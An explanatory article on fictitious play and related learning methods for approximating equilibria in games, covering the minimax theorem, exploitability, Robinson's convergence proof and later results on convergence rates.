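# Fictitious play, iterated best response and self-play as ways to approximate equilibria in games

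## Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

Fictitious play, iterated best response and self-play are methods for finding strong strategies in a game by playing it many times. Each method repeatedly estimates how the opponent plays, works out a good reply, then updates the estimate. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, the estimate is the average of the opponent's past play. In iterated best response, it is only the opponent's latest strategy. In self-play, a program trains against itself, its past versions or copies that learn alongside it. Economists have used these methods to model how people learn, and AI researchers have built on them to train programs for poker, board games and video games. Most of the theory concerns whether the process ends up at or near a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. This depends heavily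 on the kind of game.

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Two players choose at the same moment, and the loser pays the winner 1. A payoff matrix records the result of every pair of choices. This one shows the winnings of the player who picks the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

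The column player's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not sum to zero, so each player's payoffs need a separate matrix. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both lose if they collide and both gain if they don't.

A player using a pure strategy always plays the same row or column, while a player using a mixed strategy chooses among them at random with fixed probabilities. Let $A$ be the matrix of payoffs to the row player, $x$ the row player's probabilities and $y$ the column player's. Then $(Ay)_i$ is the row player's average payoff from playing row $i$ against $y$, and $(A^\top x)_j$ is the row player's average payoff from playing $x$ against column $j$.

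A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other players. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, describe a simple program that plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Against it, rock earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round, scissors earns 0 and paper loses 0.4, so the best response is to play rock every time. Some pure strategy is always among the best responses, because a mixture earns a weighted average of what its parts earn, which cannot exceed the largest of them. This causes much of the trouble with learning by best response, because the replies tend to be pure and jump from one extreme to another, while the equilibrium may be a mixture.

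Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in any pair of them at least one player would gain by switching. Its only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing each option with probability one third. Against that mixture every choice has an expected payoff of 0, so neither player gains or loses by switching alone. A player's only reason to keep to one third each is that the opponent could exploit any other mixture.

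Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix. He constructed a continuous rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that currently earn more than the player's mixture does. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged, and Nash showed that the unchanged combinations are exactly the equilibria. The proof does not show that players who keep adjusting in this way, or in any other, will reach an equilibrium.

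### The minimax theorem and what it buys

Two-player zero-sum games have a much stronger theory. If the row player must announce a mixed strategy first, and the column player then chooses the reply that is worst for the row player, the most the row player can secure is $\max_x \min_j (A^\top x)_j$. If the column player announces first and both play optimally, the row player earns $\min_y \max_i (Ay)_i$. The second value is at least as large as the first because replying second can never hurt. With pure strategies the difference can be large. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the row player loses 1 when announcing a pure choice first and wins 1 when replying to one.

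The minimax theorem is the discovery that mixing closes this difference completely. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem, according to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, and von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, published the proof. In every finite two-player zero-sum game,

$$\max_x \min_j (A^\top x)_j = \min_y \max_i (Ay)_i = v.$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game, which is what the row player earns on average when both players play as well as possible. It is 0 in rock-paper-scissors, but it need not be 0 in a game where one player has a built-in advantage.

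In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the game's value $v$ on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy exactly. To see why, let $(x, y)$ be an equilibrium at which the row player earns $w$. Since $y$ is a best response to $x$, no strategy of the column player can push $x$ below $w$. Since $x$ is a best response to $y$, no strategy of the row player can earn more than $w$ against $y$. So $x$ guarantees at least $w$ and $y$ concedes at most $w$, which means $w = v$. A player using $x$ can still do worse than $v$ through bad luck, and may miss the chance to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with probability one third earns zero on average against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every round.

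A second consequence is that equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable. Suppose $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are both equilibria, and the row player plays $x_1$ while the column player plays $y_2$. The strategy $x_1$ guarantees the row player at least $v$, and $y_2$ holds the row player to at most $v$, so the payoff is exactly $v$. The same two bounds mean that neither player can gain by deviating, so $(x_1, y_2)$ is also an equilibrium. The players can therefore compute their strategies separately, without agreeing on an equilibrium in advance.

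Nash's paper includes a small general-sum game where this fails. Each player has two options. If their choices match, both earn 1, and if not, both lose 10. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both players toss a coin and lose 4.5 each on average. But if one player aims to match on the first option and the other on the second, both lose 10, although each is playing an equilibrium strategy. Neither option is safe, since its payoff depends entirely on what the other player does. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, remark that Nash saw that equilibrium in general games requires some way to coordinate the players' expectations of each other. The safety guarantee also fails with three or more players, even when the payoffs sum to zero.

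### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A learning method rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off it is. In a two-player zero-sum game the standard measure is the duality gap,

$$\max_i (Ay)_i - \min_j (A^\top x)_j,$$

which adds up what both players could gain by switching to a best response. Farina, in *Learning in games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, calls it the saddle point gap. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium.

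Suppose the column player uses the scissors-heavy mixture from above, $y$ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the row player leans towards rock with $x$ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The three rows earn the row player 0.4, −0.4 and 0 against $y$, so the first term is 0.4. With $x$, the row player gets 0, −0.25 and 0.25 against the three columns, so the second term is −0.25. The gap is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

Adding up what each player could gain by switching strategies gives the same number. With these strategies, the row player earns 0.1 per round on average. Switching to pure rock would raise that to 0.4, a gain of 0.3. The column player loses 0.1 and could win 0.25 by switching to pure paper, a gain of 0.35. The two gains add up to 0.65.

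A closely related measure, exploitability, is how much a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy beyond the game's value. Papers scale it in at least three ways, and the pair above would get a different score under each.

Some sources score each player's strategy separately. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a player's exploitability as the shortfall from the game's value when that player meets a best response, which gives 0.25 for $x$ and 0.4 for $y$. Others report the sum, here 0.65. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls this sum NashConv and adds that it is called exploitability when there are two players. Others halve the sum, to 0.325. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) does this because half the sum is what a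 worst-case opponent earns on average when taking each seat half the time. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (Walton and Lisy, 2021), which re-ran many published algorithms, also uses the halved version, after finding that the original papers used either scale and sometimes reported poker results in thousandths of a blind (the forced opening bet) per hand.

In a few papers, it is unclear which definition of exploitability applies. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as an average payoff, but then state that an exploitability of 2δ gives a δ-Nash equilibrium, meaning one where neither player can gain more than δ by switching. That is true only if exploitability is the sum of the two players' possible gains, not the average, and the two gains are equal. The factor of two matters little within one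 paper, but it can reverse a comparison between two papers.

Computing exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game, which is infeasible for a game as large as Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a second program to act as the best-responding opponent. An imperfect opponent wins no more than a perfect one, so the result is a lower bound, and a program may still have a weakness if the trained opponent finds none. Exact computation is feasible for games of moderate size. Rudolph and colleagues did it for five games with millions of distinct decision situations, in under two minutes each on ordinary hardware.

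### Hidden information

Chess and Go are games of perfect information because both players see the whole position. In poker, a player sees their own cards but not the opponent's, so they have to act the same way in every situation that looks the same to them. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set. Rock-paper-scissors is also a game of imperfect information, because the players move at the same time and neither can see the other's move before choosing.

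Perfect-information games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In games with hidden information, players usually have to randomise, because a player who bets only on strong cards reveals them by betting. Nash solved a toy poker game for three players, each holding one card that is either high or low. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens with a high card only about 31% of the time, and the third player bluffs with a low card about 64% of the time when the other two have passed.

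Hidden information also affects the size of the problem. In a game with several moves, a pure strategy is a complete plan that gives an action for every situation the player might face, or information set (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015, *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*). Ten information sets with three possible actions each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, and each plan would be a row in the payoff matrix. Real poker has a payoff matrix in principle, but it is too large to write down. A behavioural strategy is more practical because it stores one set of probabilities per information set, which in the small example means ten sets of three numbers.

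### Three reasons to study learning in games

Researchers study these methods for different purposes, and a result that matters for one can be irrelevant to another. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) criticized the literature for mixing up at least five agendas, three of which matter most for fictitious play and related methods.

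Learning procedures can be used to compute an equilibrium, though Shoham and colleagues concede that they are seldom the fastest option. Linear programming efficiently solves two-player zero-sum games with a matrix of manageable size. Learning procedures are simple, however, and can work where the matrix is too large to write out. For general-sum games, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and computer scientists believe that no efficient general algorithm exists for such problems.

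Another purpose of learning rules is to explain how people might come to play an equilibrium at all. Fudenberg and Levine call this, together with prediction, the central concern for economists. A rule used for this purpose should plausibly resemble what people do, and Fudenberg and Levine warn against valuing a rule mainly because it converges.

The remaining purpose is to train a player that wins. Shoham and colleagues argue that someone who simply played the equilibrium in a rock-paper-scissors tournament would not win. They cite the 2005 world championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants and whose winner credited the victory to reading opponents' minds. Lanctot and colleagues tested this by having 43 tournament programs play each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The equilibrium strategy, uniform random play, earned an average of 0 per match, as the theory predicts. The best program,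 Greenberg, earned 288 by spotting patterns in its opponents' choices. Always playing rock lost 610 on average, and lost all 1,000 rounds against the opponent that exploited it most.

Fudenberg and Levine thought the tournament a poor test, because there is no reason to expect the winner to be playing an equilibrium strategy. For an economist, the relevant question is whether the entrants' strategies as a whole resemble an equilibrium. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain behaviour, but it does not help somebody who wants to win.

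Rock-paper-scissors is also an extreme case. Every choice does equally well against the one-third mixture, so the equilibrium player never profits from a bad opponent. In poker, an opponent can lose money even against a player who isn't trying to exploit them, for instance by folding a hand that cannot lose. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, a strategy with low exploitability, even if not zero, tends to beat its opponents reliably in practice.

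## Brown's method and Robinson's proof, 1949–1951

George Brown developed fictitious play as a way to compute equilibria while at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, when digital computers were just coming into use. Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, presented several systems of equations that come to rest at the solution of a game, some of them suited to digital computers. He published *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play* in 1951. It appeared in the papers of a Chicago conference on mathematics in economics, which RAND had supported, according to *Book Reviews* (1952).

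Brown was also interested in linear programming, the problem of minimising a linear cost under linear constraints. In October 1949 he pointed out that any such problem can be turned into a two-player zero-sum game, so a fast way to solve games would also solve linear programs (Brown, 1949, *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*). The exact solution lies at a corner of the region that the constraints enclose, but checking every corner is impractical unless the problem is tiny. Von Neumann, the mathematician George Dantzig and others had proposed iterative methods, but the number of steps these needed seemed to grow faster than the number of rows and columns.

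Brown's alternative is based on a statistician who knows no game theory and must play the same game repeatedly. Each time, the statistician might reasonably choose whatever would have done best against the opponent's choices so far. The algorithm simulates two such statisticians playing each other, and the play is called fictitious because nobody actually plays.

Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the frequencies with which the row and column players have used their strategies in the first $t$ rounds. In the version that most textbooks now give, the choices in the next round are

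$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i\,(A y_t)_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j\,(A^\top x_t)_j .$$

Each player picks a pure best response to the opponent's average strategy. The new choice enters that player's own average with weight $1/(t+1)$, so later rounds shift the average less and less. The opening moves are arbitrary, and any rule can settle ties.

The method suited early machines because each round needs little arithmetic. The computer keeps a running total for each row, which is what that row would have earned against all the column player's choices so far, and a similar total for each column. After each round it adds one column of the matrix to the row totals and one row of the matrix to the column totals, then finds the largest row total and the smallest column total. Washburn (2001), in *A New Kind of Fictitious Play*, notes that this takes only addition and comparison, and little memory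 beyond the matrix. A 40 × 40 game takes 80 additions per round. Staff at Harvard's Computation Laboratory told Brown that their Mark III computer could run 1,000 rounds of a game that size in well under an hour.

The totals also show how accurate the answer is after any round. The smallest column total divided by the number of rounds is the payoff that the row player's average strategy guarantees, so it cannot exceed the game's value $v$. The largest row total divided by the number of rounds cannot be below $v$. UCLA's lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* work through a 3 × 3 game with a value of 0.5. The row player has a strategy that guarantees 0.385 after 13 rounds and one that guarantees 0.484 after 91. The column player needs only two rounds to find a strategy that concedes no more than 0.5. The bounds move up and down from round to round, so a user keeps the best pair found so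 far. The simplex method, Dantzig's standard algorithm for linear programming, gives no answer until it finishes.

Brown had no proof that the bounds always meet. His evidence was experience with the method, a related system of differential equations, and a worksheet of 25 rounds on a game with four rows and three columns, which he deliberately started from a poor choice. On the worksheet, the difference between the bounds shrank roughly in proportion to $1/t$. He conjectured that this rate held in general and did not depend much on the size of the matrix. He admitted that high accuracy would still be laborious to reach, and he suggested using fictitious play to get close and another method to finish.

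### Taking turns or moving together

Brown's version differs slightly from the rule above because his players take turns. The row player moves first in each round, and the column player replies to an average that includes that move, so $x_{t+1}$ replaces $x_t$ in the column player's formula. In rock-paper-scissors, if the row player opens with rock, the column player answers with paper in the same round. The row player then plays scissors, and the column player, facing an average of half rock and half scissors, plays rock.

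Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traced how the turn-taking version dropped out of the literature. Brown's 1949 report mentioned simultaneous moves only as a minor variant. Robinson treated both versions, and two well-known textbooks of the late 1950s described only turn-taking. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley used simultaneous moves for simplicity. A 1983 textbook by Szép and Forgó still described turn-taking in detail before switching to simultaneous moves for the proof. Berger knew of no later work on fictitious play that mentioned turn-taking.

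For two-player zero-sum games, the method converges whether the players update together or take turns, though the choice may affect the speed. Robinson noticed that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples, and UCLA's notes report the same. The choice matters more in other games. Suppose two players want to choose the same one of two options but start with different ones. If they move together, each switches to the option the other is abandoning, so they still don't match. If they take turns, the second player copies the first. Berger used this difference to prove convergence for a large class of potential games, in which one shared function tracks every player's incentive to change strategy.

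### Why the average matters

In iterated best response, each player responds only to the opponent's latest move. If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, both then play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and the cycle never ends. At every step, the current pair of strategies has a duality gap of 2, the largest possible in this game.

The frequencies over the whole cycle match the equilibrium of one third each only because the payoffs are symmetrical. If rock's win over scissors pays 2 instead of 1, paper is still the best reply to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, so the cycle and its frequencies stay the same. The equilibrium, however, is now to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against frequencies of one third each, either player could earn 1/3 per round by playing rock, so the average strategies have a gap of 2/3 however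 long the players continue. In fictitious play, the larger payoff goes into the running totals and so changes how long the players stay with each move.

### Rock-paper-scissors round by round

The whole run of fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors can be worked out by hand when the payoffs are the ordinary ones and both players move simultaneously. Both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so they always make the same choice and need only one set of totals.

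| Round | Rock total | Paper total | Scissors total | Both play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rock |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper (tie) |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Scissors |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | 2 | Scissors |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | 2 | Scissors |
| 9 | 1 | −3 | 2 | Scissors |
| 10 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Rock (tie) |

The totals are those at the start of each round. After nine rounds, each player has chosen rock once, paper three times and scissors five times. Against those frequencies, rock earns (5 − 3)/9 = 2/9 per round, scissors earns (3 − 1)/9 = 2/9 and paper loses 4/9. Each player could gain 2/9 by switching to a best response, so the duality gap is 4/9.

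The pattern then repeats on a larger scale. From round 10 the players choose rock seven times, then paper nine times, then scissors eleven times. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact counts. After $t = 9k^2$ rounds, for any whole number $k \geq 1$, they are

$$3k^2 - 2k \text{ (rock)}, \qquad 3k^2 \text{ (paper)}, \qquad 3k^2 + 2k \text{ (scissors)}.$$

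The largest total at that point is $2k$, so the gap is $2 \times 2k/9k^2 = 4/(9k)$, which equals $4/(3\sqrt{t})$. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the gap is 4/90, or about 0.044. A hundred times as many rounds make the gap ten times smaller. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,000 rounds.

The runs get longer because the next choice starts further behind each time. While both players choose rock, rock's total stays fixed, since rock draws with itself, and paper's total rises by 1 each round until it overtakes rock's and the players switch. At $t = 9k^2$ paper's total is $-4k$ and rock's is $2k$, so the next run of rock lasts $6k + 1$ rounds. After 900 rounds the players choose rock 61 times in a row, and an opponent who replied with paper would win every one of those rounds. The players' current choices never get closer to equilibrium, but their average does, because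 each run, though longer than the one before, is a smaller share of the whole history.

The tie-breaking rule also matters. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that the largest total stays bounded under a cyclical rule, which settles a tie in favor of the move that beats the other. In the run above, this rule makes the players switch to scissors in round 4, and from then on they play each move for three rounds in a row. The largest total stays at 1, and the gap after $t$ rounds is only $2/t$, the speed that Brown had hoped for.

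### Robinson's proof

RAND offered a $200 prize for settling whether Brown's method always converges. Julia Robinson, a logician from Berkeley, spent the 1949–50 academic year at RAND and took up the problem after several people there had failed to solve it and von Neumann had looked at it. In a memoir reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, an online archive on the lives of mathematicians, Robinson recalls that she solved it but did not receive the prize because she was a RAND employee. She did not work on game theory again.

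Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, published the proof in six pages. It needs no mathematics beyond inequalities and induction. Let $V(t)$ be the list of row totals after $t$ rounds and $U(t)$ the list of column totals. Define

$$D(t) = \max V(t) - \min U(t).$$

If all the totals start at zero, $D(t)/t$ equals the duality gap of the two average strategies. Robinson therefore had to show that $D(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, as it does in the rock-paper-scissors run, where $D$ is $4k$ when $t$ is $9k^2$.

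Each total changes by at most $a$ in one round, where $a$ is the largest absolute payoff in the matrix. Robinson's proof calls a row *eligible* in a stretch of rounds if its total was the largest, or tied for largest, at some moment in the stretch, and a column eligible if its total was the smallest, or tied for smallest, at some moment. An eligible row or column was therefore a best response at some point in the stretch, whether or not a player chose it.

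Suppose every row and column is eligible at some point in a stretch of $T$ rounds. The column with the largest total at the end had the smallest total at some moment in the stretch, and it has risen by at most $aT$ since then. The smallest column total can have fallen by at most $aT$ since that moment. So at the end of the stretch the column totals lie within $2aT$ of one another, and the same argument shows that the row totals do too.

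To get from these two spreads to $D$, Robinson had to compare row totals with column totals. Weight the row totals by the row player's frequencies $x_t$, and the column totals by the column player's frequencies $y_t$. When the totals start at zero, both weighted averages equal $t\,x_t^\top A y_t$. The smallest row total is at most this number and the largest column total is at least this number, so $\min V \leq \max U$. Combining this with the two spreads gives

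$$D \leq 4aT$$

at the end of the stretch. This bound depends only on the length of the stretch. It is the same whether the stretch begins in round 10 or round 10 million, so a stretch in which everything is eligible wipes out whatever gap had built up before it.

**When some row or column is not eligible.** If one row is never a best response during a stretch, its total never influences a choice, so the players behave exactly as they would in the smaller game without that row. Robinson argues by induction on the size of the matrix, so she can assume the result for every smaller game. The induction starts with a game of one row and one column, where $D$ is always zero.

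There is a complication, because play in the smaller game begins in the middle of a run, with totals that are not zero. Robinson therefore proved the theorem for any starting totals that satisfy $\min U(0) = \max V(0)$. Adding the same constant to every column total changes none of the players' choices, and the right constant makes the totals at the start of the stretch satisfy this condition. The induction then shows that for any small number $\varepsilon$ there is a length $T$, the same for all starting totals, such that

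$$D(s + T) < D(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T$$

for any stretch of $T$ rounds, starting after round $s$, in which some row or column is not eligible. The gap can grow in such a stretch, but only slowly.

**Putting the cases together.** Divide the $t$ rounds into consecutive stretches of length $T$, with any leftover rounds at the beginning. Find the last stretch in which every row and column was eligible. At its end, $D$ is at most $4aT$, regardless of what happened earlier. Each later stretch adds less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T$, and together these additions come to less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon t$. So

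$$D(t) < 4aT + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon t.$$

If there was no stretch in which everything was eligible, the same bound holds, because $D$ is at most $2aT$ after the leftover rounds at the beginning. Once $t$ is at least $8aT/\varepsilon$, the term $4aT$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon t$, so $D(t) < \varepsilon t$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the gap $D(t)/t$ tends to zero. The value $v$ always lies between the two bounds, so both converge to it.

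### What Robinson proved

The theorem applies to every finite two-player zero-sum game, with any opening moves and any rule for breaking ties, whether the players take turns or move simultaneously. The payoff guaranteed by each player's average strategy converges to the value of the game. If a game has several equilibria, the average strategies approach the set of equilibria but need not settle on one.

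A player can do badly along the way even if their average strategy ends up close to equilibrium. UCLA's notes give an example in which the row player wins √2 if both players choose their first option, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. The value of this game is about 0.59. If the row player follows fictitious play and the column player knows it, the column player can predict every move, because there are no ties after the first round. The column player then always chooses the other option, and the row player earns nothing. Yet the row player's frequencies converge to the equilibrium mixture. Someone who drew moves at random with those frequencies, instead of playing them in a predictable order, would earn close to 0.59 on average.

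The proof also gives a bound on convergence time that is too loose to be useful. The length $T$ for one matrix depends on the corresponding length for smaller matrices, and the requirement gets stricter at each step. Rock-paper-scissors takes four deletions to reduce to a single entry, and with Robinson's constants the proof guarantees a gap below $\varepsilon$ only after $262{,}144/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. For a gap of 0.01 that is about 26 trillion rounds, while the run above needed about 18,000. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved that for any fixed power of $1/t$ there is a zero-sum game in which the gap shrinks more slowly, so no sharper analysis could give a single polynomial rate for all games.

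## How fast fictitious play converges, 1959–2026

Robinson's induction removes rows and columns one at a time, and every removal makes the guarantee slower. In 1958 the mathematician Harold Shapiro worked out the total cost. In a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the duality gap after $t$ rounds is

$$O\left(t^{-1/(m+n-2)}\right),$$

which means that it is at most $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ times a constant that depends on the game. For rock-paper-scissors the exponent is −1/4, so the number of rounds grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, as it did in the 26-trillion-round guarantee. A year later Samuel Karlin, in a textbook on game theory, conjectured a much faster rate of $O(t^{-1/2})$ for every zero-sum game, whatever its size.

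The two rates give very different running times. If we ignore constants, players in a game with ten rows and ten columns need $100^2$ = 10,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01 under Karlin's rate and $100^{18} = 10^{36}$ under Shapiro's. A computer playing a billion rounds per second would take more than $10^{19}$ years to play that many. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*, point out that the $O$ in Shapiro's rate hides a factor of $a\,2^{m+n}$, where $a$ is the largest absolute payoff. If $a$ is 1, this factor is about a million here and raises the requirement to roughly $10^{144}$ rounds.

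Robinson's proof tracks $D(t)$, the duality gap multiplied by the number of rounds $t$. In these terms, Karlin conjectured that $D$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{t}$, as it does in rock-paper-scissors when the players break ties in a fixed order. No better rate could hold for all games, because $D$ grows like $\sqrt{t}$ in Matching Pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Simulations were consistent with Karlin's conjecture, and several related learning algorithms provably shrink the duality gap at the conjectured rate of $t^{-1/2}$. But for more than fifty years, nobody improved on Shapiro's bound for games with three or more options per player.

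### A counterexample built from ties

In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), Daskalakis and Pan showed that the conjecture fails if players may break ties arbitrarily. In their game, each player chooses one of $n$ options, and the row player wins 1 if the choices match and nothing otherwise, so the payoff matrix is the identity matrix. At equilibrium both players choose uniformly at random.

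Under fictitious play in this game, the row player chooses whichever option the column player has used most, and the column player chooses whichever option the row player has used least. The counts are small whole numbers, so ties are frequent.

With three options, the slow run goes through repeated cycles. Suppose the row player has used all three options equally often, and the column player has used option 3 the most, so that its count for option 3 exceeds each of the row player's counts by $D$. For the next $3D$ rounds the row player keeps choosing option 3, while the column player chooses options 1 and 2 until all three of its counts are level. The row player breaks this tie by dropping option 3. The column player also avoids option 3, because the row player has used it $3D$ more times than each of the others. Both therefore play only options 1 and 2, as if the game had two options, for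 another $6D$ rounds, until the row player's counts are level again.

In the two-option game, breaking each tie in the least helpful way makes $D$ grow like the square root of the number of rounds. Each cycle of the three-option run lasts $9D$ rounds, so it adds roughly $\sqrt{D}$ to $D$. After $i$ cycles, $D$ is proportional to $i^2$ and the number of rounds to $i^3$, so the gap is proportional to $1/i$, or $t^{-1/3}$. Placing this run inside a four-option game gives $t^{-1/4}$, and repeating the step gives $t^{-1/n}$ for $n$ options. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 with ten options takes $10^{20}$ rounds. Shapiro's bound is not far off in this setting, since its exponent also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

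The construction needs a tie-breaking rule that changes during play. The row player must stick with option 3 at one moment and abandon it at another, and the favoured option differs from cycle to cycle. Daskalakis and Pan therefore split the conjecture into a strong version, which allows arbitrary tie-breaking and which they refuted, and a weak version, which allows only a consistent order or random choice. In their preliminary simulations, fictitious play with random tie-breaking converged at Karlin's rate on both the identity matrix and games with random payoffs.

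They also argued that the result makes fictitious play a less plausible account of how people come to play an equilibrium. That conclusion depends on whether anyone would break ties this way. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, called the slow run "by no means natural" and studied players who always break ties in the same fixed order, as a computer does by default when it looks for the largest entry in a list.

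With that rule they proved Karlin's rate for every matrix with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, including the identity matrix. Play alternates between phases in which the two players choose the same option and phases in which they choose different ones. Each pair of phases raises $D$ by at most a constant and lasts at least as many rounds as the value of $D$ at its start. If $D$ rises by 1 each time, then after $s$ pairs $D$ equals $s$ and the number of rounds is about $1 + 2 + \dots + s$, or $s^2/2$. So $D$ grows like $\sqrt{t}$. The bound depends on the largest payoff but not on the number of options.

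A second confirmation comes from *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, which proves Karlin's rate for games with the cyclic structure of rock-paper-scissors but any number of options and wins of different sizes. The proof holds under any tie-breaking rule, provided that both players start from the same strategy. Together, the two results suggested that the weak conjecture might hold in general and that ties were the only obstacle.

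### Wang's ten-by-ten game

Wang refuted the weak conjecture in 2025 with a single game in which no ties occur after the opening move, so that the tie-breaking rule is irrelevant. Nine of its ten options form three blocks, each a copy of rock-paper-scissors. Writing $R$ for the rock-paper-scissors matrix and $B$ for a three-by-three matrix of small negative numbers, the payoffs are

$$\begin{pmatrix} R & B & -B \\ -B & R & B \\ B & -B & R \end{pmatrix}.$$

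While both players choose from block 1, they go through the usual runs of rock, paper and scissors. Each round also slightly raises the totals of the options in block 2, because the entries of $-B$ are positive, and slightly lowers those in block 3. Eventually block 2 overtakes block 1 and the players move to block 2, then later to block 3 and back to block 1.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the largest total rises only when the players switch options, and the runs between switches keep getting longer. The slowdown in Wang's game occurs because, while one block is idle, play in the other two brings the totals of its options closer together again. When the players return to that block, the runs are short and the switches frequent, much as they would be early in a new game.

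The $k$-th visit to a block lasts a number of rounds proportional to $k^2$ and raises the largest total by an amount proportional to $k$. After $k$ visits, the largest total is therefore proportional to $k^2$ and the number of rounds $t$ to $k^3$. The gap is the largest total divided by $t$, so it is proportional to $1/k$, and so to $t^{-1/3}$. Making the gap ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times in rock-paper-scissors.

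The blocks change over at the right moment each time only if the entries of $B$ satisfy a system of equations. Wang found a solution by computer search. Both players choose the tenth option in the first round and never again. Its payoffs give the other nine options the starting totals required for the pattern, with small offsets that prevent later ties.

The slower convergence is already visible after 81,000 rounds, when Wang's formulas give a gap of about 0.012 and ordinary rock-paper-scissors has reached 0.005. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes a million rounds at Wang's rate and 10,000 at Karlin's.

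### Slower than any fixed power

Wang's result left open whether fictitious play without ties can converge more slowly than $t^{-1/3}$. In November 2026 Abernethy and colleagues showed that it can. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, they constructed a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ options per player in which the gap shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/k}$. The game for $k = 2$ is rock-paper-scissors with one extra opening option, and the games for $k = 3$, $4$ and $5$ have 11, 20 and 31 options. As in Wang's game, both players begin with a prescribed option and every later best response is unique.

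Each game contains the previous one. Like Robinson's proof, the construction uses the fact that adding the same amount to every total changes none of the players' choices. Starting from rock-paper-scissors, the players go through a long stretch of the usual runs, for example those numbered $q$ to $2q - 1$. Extra options then shift the totals so that they are all higher but their differences are what they would have been at the start of run $q + 1$. The players then go through almost the same stretch again. Each stretch lasts about $q^2$ rounds and raises the largest total by about $q$, so after about $q$ stretches the largest total is about $q^2$ after about $q^3$ rounds, as in Wang's game. Repeating the procedure with the enlarged game as the starting point gives a total of about $q^3$ after about $q^4$ rounds, and so on.

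This works by adding two kinds of option. The first is a single "endpoint" option, whose total stays just below the leader's throughout the stretch and overtakes it exactly when the stretch ends. Playing it once brings in the second kind, two groups of "reset" options. One group lowers all the old totals, and the other raises them again by the right amounts. The hard part is choosing the payoffs, because they are fixed before play begins and the same numbers must produce the correct switches in every stretch, however long. Wang's approach uses three copies of the smaller game, so repeating it directly would triple the size at every step. Keeping one copy and adding $2k + 3$ options makes the size grow only quadratically.

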